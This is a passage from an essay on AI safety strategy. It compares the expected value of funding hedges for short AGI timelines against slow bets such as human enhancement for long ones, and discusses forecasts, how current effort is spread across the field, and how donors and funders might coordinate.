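| Chance of a long timeline | Gain from a fourth weak bet | Success rate a hedge needs to beat it | Success rate needed to beat a fourth strong bet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 8.2 points | 41% | 2.6% |
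| 50% | 5.1 points | 10% | 0.64% |
| 20% | 2.0 points | 2.6% | 0.16% |
| 5% | 0.5 points | 0.54% | 0.03% |

Because a fourth strong bet adds almost nothing, even a hedge that will probably fail is a better use of the money.

Using Gan's figures, a campaign inside a company might reach the 2.6% needed to break even if it had an 11% chance of producing the whole fall in risk from 75% to 51%. In the version where the risk starts at 25%, it would need a 23% chance. Employees might manage that at a company whose leaders already worry about safety, but it would be optimistic to expect it where leaders don't.

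This example has only two kinds of world. It leaves out the years between 2028 and the distant dates when enhancement might work, which matter to people with longer timelines. Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, reports that Ege Erdil gives about a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 that produces AI more competent than any human expert, while Kokotajlo gives more than 50%. Erdil's median for full automation is 2040.

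Suppose slow bets can work only if full automation comes after 2040. On Erdil's forecasts, a fourth weak bet would add 5.1 percentage points, and a hedge that worked only before 2029 would need a 26% success rate to match it. For someone who gave full automation a 50% chance of coming before 2029 and a 20% chance of coming after 2040, the hedge would need only about 4%. But most of these hedges, such as an experienced team of assessors, would remain useful after 2028. If the hedge worked equally well at any time up to 2040, the success rate required on Erdil's forecasts would fall from 26% to about 10%.

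### The case for acting on short timelines

Fewer people will have the chance to help if AI arrives soon, so each one should matter more. Suppose the effort going into AI safety grows by 25% a year. The total over two years would be 2.25 times this year's effort, and the total over twenty years would be about 340 times. One person's work this year would therefore make up a share of the total about 150 times larger if AI arrived in two years rather than twenty. That overstates the difference in impact, since a good early contribution to a long effort can make all the later work easier.

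The near future is also easier to plan for. Delaney points out in *What timelines to act on* that people can act more effectively when they can foresee how AI will develop. A safety technique designed for today's models will probably still be relevant in 2028, but by 2045 AI may use different methods and come from companies that don't exist yet.

Delaney adds that someone who thinks AI will probably go well might expect most of the disasters to happen in worlds where it arrives unusually early. To prevent a disaster, they should prepare for those worlds, even if they think AI will probably arrive later.

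Multiplier's *Timelines to what?* reports how the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt roughly divides what he calls "decision importance" over the coming years: 15% before 2029, 25% in 2029–2032, 20% in 2033–2036 and 40% after that. Multiplier argues that you should then adjust these shares for where your work makes the most difference. If work aimed at the first period were three times as effective as other work, that period's share would rise from 15% to about 35%. That work would have to be nearly six times as effective for short timelines to outweigh all the later periods together.

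The last argument is that long-term work can wait. If AI hasn't arrived by 2029, people can turn to slower projects then, but if it arrives early, they can't go back to 2027 to prepare. This argument works well for some projects, but it is harder to apply to enhancement, because delaying the start also delays the finish.

Suppose a team could either start an enhancement programme now or spend two years on a hedge first, which would delay the programme's rescue from year 40 to year 42. The delay does harm only if AGI arrives between years 40 and 42, and the hedge helps only if AGI arrives within the next two years. If AGI is equally likely to arrive in any given year, provided it hasn't already, the hedge is worth doing first when its chance of success exceeds the chance that AGI is still absent after 40 years. With a 10% yearly chance of AGI, that threshold is 1.5%, so even a poor hedge is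 worth doing first. With a 5% yearly chance, it is 13%, and the team should probably start with enhancement. This comparison favours enhancement because it assumes the rescue would certainly work.

### The case for acting on long timelines

Some people will be able to help much more later than they can now. A student who studies AI policy today will have little influence in 2027 but might run an agency in the 2040s. According to Multiplier, a master's degree is a fairly flexible investment because it is useful in many of the scenarios where AI doesn't arrive before 2029. Research designed only for a distant future is riskier, because researchers have to guess what AI development will look like by then and many more people may be working on the problem.

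A project with a lead time of five years can be worth doing even if timelines are fairly short. If an author thinks there is a 20% chance that AI will transform the world before a new book could have any effect, the book loses only about a fifth of its expected value. Writing it might still be the author's best option, especially if the alternative is lobbying and the author is bad at it. But the loss would be much larger for someone who accepted the AI Futures Project's latest forecasts.

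Politics could improve with time as well. Someone who thinks the Trump administration won't restrain AI might put more hope in the government that follows it in January 2029. And a community that prepares only for an early arrival could lose credibility if nothing dramatic happens. In *Consider chilling out in 2028*, Valentine (2025) proposes something like a "collective stop loss order", a term for an investor's instruction to sell a share if its price falls to a set level. If the situation in 2028 felt much as it did in mid-2025, people would seriously reconsider their focus on doom. The events of 2026 make it less likely that 2028 will feel that way, but agreeing on a date to review the strategy is still sensible.

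People also argue that short-timeline worlds offer too little hope to be worth much effort. Benson-Tilsen calls very short timelines "pretty intractable" because he sees few ways to avoid disaster within five years unless alignment is easy, though he still wants people to try.

### Does playing to your outs justify betting on a long timeline?

In card games, an out is a card that would turn a losing hand into a winning one. If only an ace can save you, you should play as if the next card will be an ace, however unlikely that is. *Playing to your outs* in AI safety means acting on the assumption that you are in a world where winning is still possible. Benson-Tilsen uses this argument to support enhancement, and he warns against projects that make steady progress but don't improve the chances of overall success.

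The argument justifies putting everything into slow bets only if short-timeline worlds are nearly hopeless. In the example with a 20% chance of a long timeline, the argument holds if the best available hedge has less than a 2.6% chance of success.

We can also test it by asking how much the same effort would help in each kind of world. Suppose humanity has a 50% chance of surviving if the timeline is long, and the effort would double the odds (the chance of survival divided by the chance of extinction). The chance would then rise from 50% to 67%. Because long-timeline worlds have a 20% probability, the overall gain is 3.3 percentage points.

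If the chance of survival in a short-timeline world is only 1%, doubling the odds there raises it to about 2%, an overall gain of 0.8 points. The slow bets are then much better, even though the short timeline is four times as likely. But if the chance of survival starts at 10%, doubling the odds raises it to 18%, an overall gain of 6.5 points. Bets on the short timeline become better than the slow bets once the starting chance of survival is above about 4.6%.

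Some people put the chance that low because they expect alignment to take generations. They should still consider whether a quick halt is possible, since a halt doesn't require anyone to solve alignment first. If they give a quick halt even a 3% chance of saving a short-timeline world, pursuing one is better than adding a fourth weak bet in this example. Someone with no hope for fast alignment could therefore campaign for a halt within the next year instead of working on fast alignment research.

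Playing to your outs is also a rule for choosing what to do, and it gives no reason to believe that the timeline is long. Someone who starts with "my plan only works if we have 30 years" and gradually comes to expect 30 years has misused the rule.

### How do people spread their effort now?

Jurkovic complains that most nontechnical work won't pay off in time. This is his opinion, and the available surveys can't settle it because they sort work by subject rather than by how long it takes to pay off.

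Dickens, for instance, reviewed 34 areas and 77 organisations and found that communication and advocacy for putting policies into practice were neglected. This fits Jurkovic's complaint, but some advocacy takes a decade to have an effect, and some research could help next month. In *AI safety research landscape through the lens of fellowships*, Garg collected projects from four programmes that train new researchers and sorted them by theme. One theme is mechanistic interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. A project on it might help a company check next year's model, or it might need ten more years of work.

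In 2022, Larsen and colleagues came closer to counting by purpose. They guessed that about 20% of alignment researchers were trying to buy time, for example by persuading AI companies to take the risks more seriously, and recommended raising this to 40–60%. They most valued time gained at the end, when researchers would know more and have better AI tools. Their 20% figure was also an impression, and the field has changed a great deal since.

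Large funders support work that is slow to produce results. *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*, a personal essay by a staff member at the grantmaker Coefficient Giving, describes funding for university groups, career advice, workshops and training programmes. A workshop for officials might change a decision within weeks, while a university group mostly helps after its members graduate and find jobs.

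Benson-Tilsen thinks the imbalance runs the other way, at least for enhancement. Many people believe AGI is coming soon, so they all put their money elsewhere. He calls this a collective mistake even if they're right about AGI, because nobody checks what everyone else has already funded. He asks whether you would rather be the 3,000th person working on AI safety, the 300th working on AI regulation or the 3rd working on accelerating enhancement.

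He and Jurkovic can both be right. A field could have too few people trying to change what happens next year and too few stem-cell biologists, while many people work on projects that would take five years. Nobody can tell whether this is true without a count of projects by lead time, which a funder could commission cheaply.

Jurkovic's forecasts show why a field shouldn't commit to one date. In *Orienting to 3 year AGI timelines* (2024), he expected AGI at the end of 2027. By February 2026, he had moved his median to the end of 2029 because his predictions for 2025 had been slightly too aggressive. In November, he returned it to about the end of 2027 because of METR's report. Someone who followed his median would have reorganised their work twice in a year.

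Mowshowitz's test rejects plans that need more time than 2027 allows and plans with no fallback if AI takes longer. Enhancement alone fails the first half of the test. An all-out campaign for a pause in 2027 fails the second half if the campaigners have used up their money and political goodwill by 2028. Enhancement and a pause campaign together could pass both halves.

### One person or the whole portfolio?

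Having every individual pass that test would be a waste. A stem-cell biologist who spent half the week lobbying California's legislature would probably do both jobs badly. An Anthropic employee has opportunities in 2027 that almost nobody outside the company has, while a 16-year-old has almost none before 2030. These three people could agree about timelines and still be right to work on different things.

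Larsen and colleagues made a similar argument about ability. They thought the best alignment researchers might be 50 to 100 times as valuable as typical ones, so a typical researcher could do more by giving the best ones an extra year to work than by doing research. They argued that people with a real chance of being among the best should stay in research.

Donors have less reason to specialise, because money moves between fields more easily than people do. Suppose the chance of a long timeline is 20%, a slow bet has a 20% chance of succeeding if the timeline is long, and a hedge has a 3% chance if it is short. Six donors each fund one bet without looking at what the others have funded. On its own, a slow bet has a 4% chance of succeeding and a hedge has a 2.4% chance, so all six choose slow bets. The chance that at least one succeeds is then 14.8%, but it would be 16.7% with three slow bets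 and three hedges.

If the hedges succeed 6% of the time, the donors make the opposite mistake. A single hedge now adds 4.8 points, so all six donors choose hedges, which gives them a 24.8% chance of success. Replacing one hedge with a slow bet would raise that to 25.3%. This is the mistake Benson-Tilsen describes, though in this example it lowers the chance by only half a point. The example also assumes that the hedges fail independently. If they all relied on the same company's goodwill, replacing one with a slow bet would help more.

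A funder can avoid both mistakes by asking, before each grant, what it would add to what the field already has. That requires talking to other funders, and it may lead someone who is sure that AI is coming soon to pay for a biology laboratory.

Funders should also consider whether their own money is at risk. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, asks how exposed AI safety funding is to a crash in the value of AI companies, and suspects that several major donors hold much of their wealth in AI. One commenter passed on Claude's estimate of a 10% chance of a crash of around 80% within two years, and would have guessed higher. Another suggested that this might be fine, because funding would be worth much less after such a crash.

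That may be true for money meant for hedges, since a crash would probably mean superhuman AI was further away. The opposite is true for the slow bets, because a longer timeline would make enhancement and institution-building more valuable just as their donors ran short of money. A donor who wants to support this work should sell some AI shares now and set the proceeds aside.
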